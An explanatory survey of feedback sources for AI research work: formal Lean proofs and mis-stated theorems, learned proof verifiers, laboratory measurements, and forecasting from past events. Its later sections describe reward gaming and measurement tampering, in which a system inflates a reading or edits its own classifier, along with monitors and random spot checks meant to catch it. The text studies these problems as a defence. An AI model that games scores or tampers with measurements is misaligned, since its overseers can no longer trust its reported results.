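The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one the author meant. Here is an attempt to write in Lean that there are infinitely many primes:

```lean
theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The author meant that for every whole number $n$ there is a prime $p$ larger than $n$. But the arrow means "if … then", so the statement only requires some $p$ for which *if* $p$ is larger than $n$, *then* $p$ is prime. Choosing $p = 0$ always works, because 0 is never larger than $n$ and so the condition never applies. Lean accepts this as a complete proof. The same proof would work if "prime" were replaced by any other property, even one that no number has. The correct statement uses ∧, meaning "and",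 instead of the arrow.

A missing assumption or an altered definition can do the same damage, as the Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026) points out. Lean also lets authors assume extra statements as axioms. The P versus NP problem, which remains open, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* presents a "machine-verified" proof that they cannot, which relies on two added axioms. Arthanari's *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (2026) presents a proof that they can. At least one of these proofs must rely on a false assumption or prove something other than the statement in its title.

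An added assumption is harmless if it is true and readers know about it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Logical Intelligence announced in *Aleph Prover* that its AI system of that name had formalised the disproof. A mathematician who looked at the code explains in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that it proved only that the counterexample holds if a certain deep theorem of number theory does.

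People still have far less to read with a formal proof than with an ordinary one. For one release of AI results with Lean proofs, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. A careful reader would also check the definitions those statements use.

### From AlphaProof to current provers

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, an early system that learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. Few formal problems were available for training, so the researchers used a language model to translate many ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, then trained on those that Lean accepted. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that the system can prove or disprove.

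For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand to make sure the formal statements were right. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored at the level of a silver medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have nine hours in total. It spent part of that time training on its own variations of the contest problems.

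Newer systems can translate proofs into formal language as well as find them. Aleph Prover turned an entire AI-written paper into Lean, and internal research models at OpenAI and Anthropic have produced proofs, with Lean versions, of open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, some of them formalised. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. A low success rate matters much less when a reliable proof checker can discard the failures.

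### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer has to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI and Anthropic published AI refutations in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time

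$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the running time eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ however small $c$ is. Anthropic's model found its core algorithm with no human input, as Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, so somebody had to check that the formal statement still refuted the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that it did. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination for any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, which the paper does not mention. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm has no practical use, although the theoretical result stands.

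Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that were easier to understand but had weaker bounds. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof a month later. Mazor and Pass write that the main ideas are theirs but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

The VP ≠ VNP problem concerns two formulas that look almost the same. For a table of numbers with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a larger table, both combine one product for every way of picking a number from each row without using a column twice. A table with 20 rows and columns has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut using only additions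 and multiplications exists for the permanent, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, less than four hours apart. 凤凰网 puts the Lean versions at about 73,000 and 440,000 lines. The exact statement matters here too. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false, and mathematicians use a different formula for that case. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur sees the advance as far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, though how widely the new tools apply needs more study.

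A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student verifying each step of a difficult manuscript, then being unable to tell an adviser the intuition behind it. Fortnow really understood the result only years later, after co-writing a different proof. A model rewarded for producing proofs that Lean accepts has no incentive to explain the intuition behind them.

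### Learned verifiers for informal proofs

Most proofs are in ordinary language, and translating them into Lean takes work. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a model, called a verifier, to grade ordinary-language proofs (Shao et al., *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). Experts first scored model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers then rewarded the verifier for matching those scores.

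This left a loophole, because the verifier could correctly give a flawed proof a low score but invent the flaw it reported. The researchers therefore trained another model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgement as well. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier still scored proofs as accurately as before.

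The verifier then provided the reward for a model that wrote proofs. As this model improved, its proofs became harder to mark. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof, had the meta-verifier confirm any reported flaws, and used the results as new training labels. In the last two rounds, this replaced expert marking entirely. The meta-verifier can reject flaws that the verifier invents but can't find ones it misses, so a flawed proof gets full marks if the verifier misses its flaws in every run.

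Li and colleagues trained a judge without such an external reference. The judge had to infer the user's criteria from a conversation and decide whether a reply met them. They repeatedly retrained it on its own previous output while keeping the replies it judged the same. It accepted fewer replies in each round, until it was rejecting nearly all of them. Its critiques in any one round still looked plausible.

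### How far the skill carries over

Many of the hardest tasks to supervise have no answer key, tests or formal statement. Training on checkable tasks could still help if the skills carry over to them. Li and colleagues expect this, because a reward for correctness is not tied to any particular subject or wording.

Yin and colleagues measured this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the reward. In the table, MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give the percentage of open-ended requests on which another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length.

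| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, automatic answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths with an automatic check improved all four scores. The 24-point gain in programming is particularly good evidence of transfer, since the maths problems included almost no programming. Open-ended answers also improved, but the gain on AlpacaEval was only about half that from chat training with a reward model. More checkable data may not close the gap, because another model trained with an automatic check on 46 times as many questions from many subjects scored only 30.3.

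Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained on chat requests, without reference answers, did about as well on MATH500 and HumanEval as the one trained on maths. Another experiment mixed maths and chat prompts in equal parts. Scoring the maths half with the answer check instead of the reward model raised the MATH500 score from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 54.0 to 46.5.

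Part of chat training's lead may reflect style, because the reward model learned from human preferences and the language model that judged the open-ended answers may share some of them. Chat training still led on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8). The experiment also cannot show whether maths training helps on hard-to-supervise tasks, because people judge ordinary chat fairly well.

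Chandra and colleagues are sceptical that today's agents can do physics research on their own, despite Astra's near-perfect score. In their experience, agents struggle to switch from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is just as interesting. When asked to propose new problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences. Their benchmark could not test either ability, because experts had already chosen all 50 problems.

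## Laboratory measurements as feedback

No program can prove that a new alloy will survive high temperatures or that a new compound will conduct electricity without resistance, so somebody has to make the material and measure it. The result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the proposal, which makes measurement an attractive source of feedback on work that people are bad at judging. But measurements cost far more than most computed checks, and they contain errors.

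### From a proposal to a reading

A model proposes something to try, such as a recipe or a list of genes. A robot or a technician carries out the experiment, and an instrument produces a reading. Software either converts the reading into a reward for training or passes it back to the model, which uses it to make its next proposal.

*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio et al., 2026) describes SynAgent, a system that uses language models to run an automated laboratory. In 18 experiments, it deposited thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The models examined X-ray diffraction patterns and electron microscope images and repeatedly revised an explanation of how temperature affects the films. They found that crystallisation begins abruptly at a threshold temperature and that the films grow best between 650 and 690 °C.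 Most automated laboratories instead reduce each measurement to a predefined metric and let an optimisation program pick the next experiment, so nobody learns why a recipe worked.

People use "learning from experiments" to mean different things. In SynAgent, the readings improved an explanation during one series of experiments. A model can also save notes or programs to read at the start of a later session. Neither changes the model's weights, so a copy without the notes is no better than before. Training on measured rewards does change the weights, and the improvement can then carry over to new experiments without notes. Evidence that a model can do one of these things is not evidence that it can do the others.

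### Bias, noise and calibration

A simple model of the $i$-th reading of a sample is

$$r_i = f(x) + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x$ is the true state of the sample, $f(x)$ is the reading a perfect instrument would give, $b$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that varies from reading to reading with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. As with human labels, replication (averaging $n$ independent readings) cuts the random error, here to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, but leaves the bias untouched. Calibration deals with the bias. The technician measures a standard whose true value is known and corrects later readings by the difference.

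A robot experiment in *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much calibration can matter. The robot made two samples of a conductive gel from the same recipe, each in a small mould with electrodes. Their resistances were 142.3 and 115.8 ohms, which suggests that the second conducts about 23 per cent better. But resistance also depends on the shape of the mould and the position of its electrodes, so the researchers had found a correction factor for each mould by filling it with a salt solution of known conductivity. After correction, the conductivities were 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, a difference of 58 per cent. The bias here multiplies the reading instead of adding to it, but calibration works in the same way.

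A calibrated instrument can be no more accurate than the standard used to calibrate it. The salt solution in the robot's calibration task had a tolerance of 1 per cent, while repeated readings of the same mould differed by less than 0.5 per cent. A hundred more readings would have made the average more consistent without removing the error in the solution.

It also matters what the experimenter repeats. Reading one gel again reduces the instrument's noise but gives no information about how much gels from the same recipe vary. If there are $m$ samples with $n$ readings each, the random error in the recipe's average has variance

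$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{reading}}^2}{mn}$$

Only more samples can shrink the first term. When gels differ by 58 per cent and readings agree to within half a per cent, almost all the effort should go into making more gels.

### What noise costs

Suppose a model proposes two recipes, and the better one is ahead by half a standard deviation of a single measurement. An experimenter wants at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real difference. The number of independent measurements needed for each recipe is

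$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent requirements. The comparison takes 126 measurements in total. If the difference were only a quarter of a standard deviation, it would take about 500.

One run of the gel experiment produced two gels. It took 3 hours and 39 minutes, not counting waits for the human operator, and used $36 worth of access to the language model. At that rate, making 126 gels to compare just two recipes would take 230 hours and cost about $2,300 in model fees.

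Computed checks can cover far more candidates than laboratory measurements. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reports that ElementsClaw, an AI system from Chinese universities and Alibaba's research institute, screened 2.4 million crystal structures for superconductivity in the equivalent of 28 hours on one graphics processor, or about 0.04 seconds per structure. It predicted 68,000 superconductors, and the team made four of them and confirmed that they superconduct, at temperatures up to 6.5 degrees above absolute zero. But the screen only predicts superconductivity, and if a screen wrongly passed 1 per cent of 2.4 million materials that don't superconduct, it would produce 24,000 false candidates.

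Chemists may also be unable to make a material that passes the computed checks. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for insulators that could carry heat out of computer chips. Each model found an average of 1.3 to 4.0 new materials per run that passed the computed checks. Only one material, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the candidates in its laboratory.

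*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast with mathematics, where methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates work because checking each one takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. The usual compromise is to screen many candidates by computer and measure the few that pass.

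A training algorithm does not have to make 126 measurements for every comparison, because random errors average out over many updates. Noise still increases the total number of measurements that training needs. The group-based update rule common in reinforcement learning adds to this total, because a group of eight attempts at one problem requires eight experiments.

### Scores that leave out a physical condition

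An accurate instrument can still produce a misleading reward if the score ignores something that matters. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, measured how often this happens when language models run optical experiments. They used three tasks:

- In beam shaping, the model adjusts a mask so that laser light forms a target pattern.
- In structured-light reconstruction, the model projects patterns onto an object and works out the object's shape from camera images.
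- In interferometry, the model chooses measurements that reveal a light wave's phase, its position in its cycle, from the fringes where two beams overlap.

The model made its decisions in *digital twins*, simulations of the instruments in which the researchers knew the true answer. At each step it chose an operation, such as projecting another pattern, and software calculated three things from the outcome. The *score* was a single number for overall progress. The *residuals* measured how far the observations departed from particular physical conditions. The *physical performance* came from comparing the result with a reference that the model never saw.

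Some models received only the score, while others also received the residuals. The researchers also varied the instruction, asking for either the next valid operation or an immediate increase in the score. They counted a false gain whenever the score rose by more than its measurement tolerance but physical performance did not improve. The models made 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems.

| Instruction | False gains with score only | False gains with score and residuals |
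|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid operation | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Raise the score immediately | 39.0% | 1.9% |

These false gains occurred because the score missed or undercounted some errors. In beam shaping, a mask could score higher while scattering more light outside the target region, because the score did not fully count that light. In structured-light reconstruction, the score could rise because more of the surface appeared to be covered, even though the extra depth measurements were unusable. False gains were rarer in interferometry, where a better score more often went with a better phase measurement. The residuals listed problems such as stray light and unusable depths separately, so the feedback available to the model included evidence that its higher score was not progress.

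Another experiment tested whether the models needed the separate residuals or just a warning that something was wrong. With the score alone, 39.5 per cent of decisions were false gains. Adding one number that combined all the violations cut this to 11.6 per cent, and showing each residual separately cut it to 2.3 per cent. A general warning therefore prevented most of the false gains, but the models did better when they could tell which condition to fix.

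The score could even be worse than no guidance. For individual decisions, the researchers tried five alternatives to the operation the model had chosen. In structured-light reconstruction, models given only the score had picked the physically best of the six options 2 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random choice and 34 per cent for models given residuals.

On 270 further problems, models with residuals reached the physical target and stayed there 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.9 to 60.1 per cent for four other strategies. One of those strategies gave the models meaningless numbers in the same format as the residuals, so the benefit did not come from having more numbers. It also did not depend much on the language model. A fixed rule that used the same residuals needed only 0.9 percentage points more of the experimental budget on average. The rule used slightly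 less of the budget than the language models under familiar conditions and slightly more under unfamiliar ones.

Nobody trained a model on these scores. The false gains appeared when models with fixed weights chose what to do next, and training on the score would presumably make them more common, because the model would over-optimise the score. The rates also come from simulations, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison of false gains on real equipment. They did transfer finished procedures to three real instruments. In the main structured-light set-up, the new procedure used 60 per cent of the available projections, compared with 95.8 per cent for a standard method.

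The residuals also depend on people who know the instrument, because they have to decide which physical conditions to check. A condition that nobody thought of will be missing from the residuals as well as the score.

### Instruments that check each step

A measurement at the end of an experiment may show that the experiment failed without showing which step went wrong. This problem is common in long procedures. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only about 82 per cent of the time.

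LabApprentice, the system that made the gels, therefore checks each step with ordinary laboratory instruments, much as some methods score each step of a model's reasoning. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 writes programs that control a robot arm. After each step, the model records a claim about the result, for instance that a dish now holds 4 g of water. It then reads the balance and records whether the reading confirms the claim. Because the model makes the claim first, it cannot fit the claim to the reading.

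The model's weights stay fixed. Each session starts afresh, but the model can read programs, instructions and measurements saved from earlier sessions. In one task the robot had to pour equal amounts of water into two dishes, to within half a gram. None of the first three attempts got both dishes right. On the third, the model noticed that about 0.8 g of water still arrived after it had told the robot to stop pouring, and it saved a rule to stop that much earlier. On the fourth attempt the robot filled each dish correctly with a single pour. On the fifth the model revised the margin to 1.2 g, and the robot again filled both dishes correctly.

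The fifth attempt took 22 minutes of thinking, programming and robot movement. When Xu, Jia and colleagues repeated it with an empty store, it took 79 minutes and met only one of the three success criteria. Across the four repeated tasks, the last run with the store took 22 to 59 per cent less time than the first, mainly because the model had less to work out and program. These figures are rough, because the researchers ran each condition only once, on one bench with one operator.

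The gel experiment combined 13 of the 14 programs from earlier tasks, lasted several hours and met all eight of its criteria. At one point the model wrongly treated a lid as being in the robot's grip, but camera images showed it lying on the bench, so the robot picked it up again and carried on. A gel that the researchers made by hand from the same recipe had a conductivity of 0.71 siemens per metre, the same as the lower of the values for the robot's two gels. The match is reassuring, but three gels give little evidence of how consistent the robot is.

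*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from stored experience, without training. The robot prepares solutions using readings from a balance and a pH meter. One stored lesson is that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 g of acid before the next measurement. With such lessons, the robot adjusted a solution's pH in 48.2 per cent less time.

### Whether models use experimental results

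A model that does well in a series of experiments may be relying mostly on prior knowledge. Researchers can test for this by hiding the results from the model. Biologists at the drug company Genentech ran this test with CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes, usually one per cell, to find out which of them affect a trait such as cell growth. Such a gene is called a *hit*. A screen can cover thousands of genes, so choosing well which to test first saves a lot of work.

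For *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues collected 1,389 completed screens and replayed 20 of them. In each replay, a model chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds and normally learned after each round which of them were hits. The table gives each method's hits as a multiple of the number expected from random choice.

| Method | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
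| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |

The language models did use the results, but not much. The results account for about 9 per cent of Gemini's advantage over random choice and about 12 per cent of GLM's. The rest comes from prior knowledge, including general biology. The test screens date from after 2021, so the models' pretraining data may also have included reports of some of them. That would raise the models' scores when they are not given the results, and make the results look less useful than they would be in a new experiment.

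Edwards and colleagues also trained models on the recorded results, which does change the weights. Their specialised network, AssayFormer, first learned to predict hits in 1,349 earlier screens. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for hits beyond those that a version without access to the results would have found. If the reward had counted total hits, the model could have obtained much of it from prior knowledge. Reinforcement learning raised AssayFormer's score from 3.83 to 4.83. In one replayed screen, results from the first 300 genes raised the number of hits in its next batch of 100 from seven to eleven.

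AssayFormer had few results to learn from in the first rounds, when the language models performed best. The researchers therefore let a language model choose the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer choose them for the other seven. With Gemini as the language model, the combination scored 5.67 and found 27.7 per cent of all hits after testing about 5 per cent of the genes.

Training a language model directly was less successful. Qwen3.6-27B improved from 2.65 to 3.56 when it imitated GLM-5.1's choices, but reinforcement learning on recorded results then added only 0.13. Longer training or a stronger starting model might do better. AssayFormer's performance improved as the number of training screens grew, with no clear sign of levelling off.

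Replaying old screens avoids the delay and expense of new ones, but the models could only choose among experiments that somebody had already done. Whoever analysed the original screen decided how strong an effect had to be to count as a hit, so any errors in those decisions pass into the reward.

### Periodic Labs and experiments as rewards

Periodic Labs wants to train models on results from new experiments. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and the materials scientist Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded the company. It plans to build AI scientists and automated laboratories for them to use, according to its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*. One goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than existing ones. Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes the approach as reinforcement learning with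 physical reality as the signal.

In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus argues that published papers are not enough for a model to learn from. He says that two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that papers often leave out important details of how a material was made. Papers also rarely mention failures, so a model trained on them learns almost entirely from successes. Periodic's own laboratory can record the aim, method and result of an experiment, whether or not it worked.

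Agarwal (2026), a researcher at the company, points out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* that an experiment takes much longer to return a reward than a reward model does. If training continues in the meantime, the reward will be for something an older version of the model proposed. If the developer updated a model every ten minutes, a result from the four-hour gel experiment would be more than 20 versions out of date. Agarwal therefore wants training methods that work well with attempts from much older versions of the model.

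Periodic started with a smaller problem than inventing superconductors. When X-rays pass through a crystalline material, they scatter at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, and researchers use the resulting pattern to work out which crystal structures are present. Agarwal calls this task an important bottleneck and "(weakly) verifiable". Software can check a proposed mixture against the measured pattern, but the check may be weak because more than one mixture could fit.

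In mid-September 2026 the company released its first model, Periodic Neon, which interprets these X-ray patterns. According to 机器之心, it has about a trillion parameters, received further training on data from Periodic's laboratory and outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. This is evidence that laboratory data can improve a model's reading of measurements, but not yet for the larger plan, in which a model proposes a material and its reward depends on how the material turns out.

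### Measurement tampering

In *measurement tampering*, a system changes the reading without changing the thing measured. For example, a robot that has to put 4 g of water into a dish could rest a finger on the balance until the display shows 4 g. In the OPERA experiments, by contrast, the light really had moved, and the gains were false because the score left out some of the harm.

Tampering turns the bias in the measurement equation into something that depends on the system's action $a$:

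$$r_i = f(x) + b(a) + \varepsilon_i$$

If training rewards a high reading, the system can improve $f(x)$ or increase $b(a)$, and training reinforces whichever is easier. Calibration does not help much, because the balance may be accurate when the technician tests it with nobody touching the pan. Repeating the measurement does not help either, because a finger pressing steadily on the pan produces the same wrong weight every time.

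*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduced early benchmarks for this problem, using written examples with several measurements of whether an event had happened. When all the measurements were positive, a detector had to tell whether the event had really happened or the measurements had been tampered with. Roger and colleagues suggested that later work build better benchmarks, or train a model that takes actions and measure its success more directly.

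OPERA addressed part of that challenge in 2026 by comparing the score with the true result each time a model acted, although its main experiment concerned incomplete scores, not altered readings. In separate simulations, Xu, Zheng and colleagues introduced faults without warning and tested monitors designed to detect them. One monitor took an additional measurement, which used part of the experiment's budget. Developers will face the same trade-off in a real laboratory, where every check takes instrument time that could be used to test another candidate.

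The most obvious defence is to keep the instrument out of the system's control. LabApprentice put the instruments, success criteria and final labels out of the agent's reach, and a human operator did the labelling after each run. But the software that turns sensor readings into a score needs protection too. During the two-hour heating step in the gel experiment, the model monitored the hot plate with an image classifier it had written, using example pictures it had labelled itself. The classifier processed 7,388 images, and the model inspected the 216 that the software had flagged. There is no sign that this caused a problem, but a system trained to keep the displayed temperature steady might learn to change the classifier instead of controlling the hot plate.

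An independent instrument makes tampering harder, especially if it works on a different physical principle. A camera that shows the water level would expose the finger on the balance. In the OPERA hardware tests, the researchers checked the reconstructed shapes against scans from a separate laser microscope. They did not use the scans to choose the procedure, so the procedure could not exploit errors in them.

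Developers can save money by using the independent instrument on only a random sample of runs. If a system tampers with 5 per cent of its runs and the instrument always detects tampering, checking 20 runs gives a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one case, and checking 59 gives a 95 per cent chance. The sample has to be unpredictable, or a reward-seeking system could behave well only when it expects a check.

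A developer who uses a withheld reference to pick the best of 100 versions of a model will partly select for versions that score well because of errors in the reference. The developer can avoid this by using the reference only to check the final choice.

### Questions that no instrument answers

Some properties of an experiment, such as its novelty, cannot be measured in the laboratory. In another part of the OPERA study, language models wrote 53 working procedures for optical experiments. Physical tests showed that 24 performed at least as well as a comparable existing method and 11 were clear failures. Checking whether any were new required a literature search, which placed 52 of the procedures in known families of methods and found a partial match for the other one.

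People also have to decide what to measure and how much each result matters. A CRISPR screen can show that a gene affects the growth of cells in a dish, but not whether a drug that targets it would help patients enough to justify its side effects. Zitnik leaves the choice of experiments to scientists and has AI systems track how each result bears on the hypothesis behind it. If a developer rewards a model only for finding strong materials, the reward won't favor a weaker but less toxic material, even when that material would be better.

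Measurement can answer other questions, but only after a long wait. An instrument can measure a gel's conductivity on the day the gel sets. To learn whether it will still conduct after a year of use, researchers must wait a year or rely on a faster test that may age it differently.

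## Later events and simulations as feedback

The fastest way to test some work is to wait for the outcome. For example, anyone can check an election forecast once the votes are counted. The result, like a laboratory measurement, does not depend on anyone's opinion. Researchers have tried to shorten the wait by using past events, simulators and models that predict experimental results.

### Scoring a forecast

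A forecaster gives an event the probability $p$. Afterwards, the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *Brier score* is the squared error $(p - y)^2$, so lower is better. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero only when $p = q$, so the forecaster does best on average by stating the true chance. A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of either 50 or 90 per cent has an average penalty of 0.25.

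Some rules that look just as reasonable reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $y$. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent would then have an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100 per cent would have an average penalty of only 0.30. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. The forecasting company Mantic, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, found that training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because that score never exceeds 1.

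A proper scoring rule favours honest forecasts only on average. When the 70 per cent event happens, the overconfident forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 and the honest one scores 0.09. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score on 70 per cent of such questions but does much worse on the rest. Detecting the difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 165 independent questions, with the same 5 per cent limit on false alarms as in the recipe comparison.

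### Hurricane forecasts

Weather suits this kind of feedback because every forecast can be checked within days. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model, released in 2025, on a reconstruction of past global weather and a database of the tracks, strength and size of nearly 5,000 cyclones from the previous 45 years. During training, the model's errors are measured against where storms went, so the skill of human forecasters doesn't limit what it can learn. The data still contain some errors, since the reconstruction uses a physics-based weather model to fill the gaps between observations.

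Up to 6 September in the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30 per cent at five days. It roughly matched them on storm strength, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). The centre's forecasters already use AI models and rank this one among their best tools, but their path forecasts would have been more accurate on average if they had copied it.

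Storms also obey the same physics every year, and a forecast cannot change a storm's path. Elections, wars and markets are less convenient.

### Training language models on past events

Prediction markets have produced thousands of questions with dated answers. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. If a model's pretraining data end in April, developers can train it to predict events in May whose outcomes are already known, rather than waiting for new events.

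In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. They gave it news headlines from before each forecast date and used the negative Brier score as the reward. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 questions to train a model that searches the web for its own evidence. The table gives average Brier scores on questions not used in training.

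| Forecaster | Turtel and colleagues (1,265 questions) | Afifi and colleagues (265 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.254 |
| Best general model tested | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.189 |
| Always saying 50 per cent | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The model that Turtel and colleagues trained beat o1 but not the market. In a simulation, it still made a profit of more than 10 per cent by betting on every question, so its forecasts probably contained some information that the prices lacked.

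Afifi and colleagues say their model beat Claude Opus 4.5, but the gap was 0.002 on 265 questions, which could easily be chance. Both models did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent. The questions were hard because the researchers dropped those where the market price already implied more than 90 per cent certainty. Training had a clearer effect on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. The average mismatch fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. When the researchers showed the models the market price, every model's score moved close to the market's, and none reliably beat it.

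Mantic reports a larger gain in the Thinking Machines post. It trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

### Keeping the answers out

These scores mean little if the model has already seen the answers. It may have seen them in pretraining or on a web page that was updated after its listed date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used frozen monthly copies of the news and withheld anything from the last month before the answer. Afifi and colleagues used web search but blocked prediction-market sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and had another model, Claude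 Haiku, judge each remaining result.

The choice of questions can leak information too. "Will the minister resign before December?" gets an early answer only if the minister resigns. A set of resolved questions collected in June would include those about ministers who had resigned and leave out those about ministers still in office, so a model could score well by leaning towards "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by including only questions that were due to close by the time they collected the data.

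Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles. More than 40 per cent of the questions they selected gave away the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. Training on the unrepaired questions made the forecasts worse, possibly because the model learned to look for hints. Another model rewrote the faulty questions, and the researchers discarded any that still contained the answer. They also dropped questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024, which left 52,183. Most asked for a name or place, which is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these questions matched much larger commercial models of the time.

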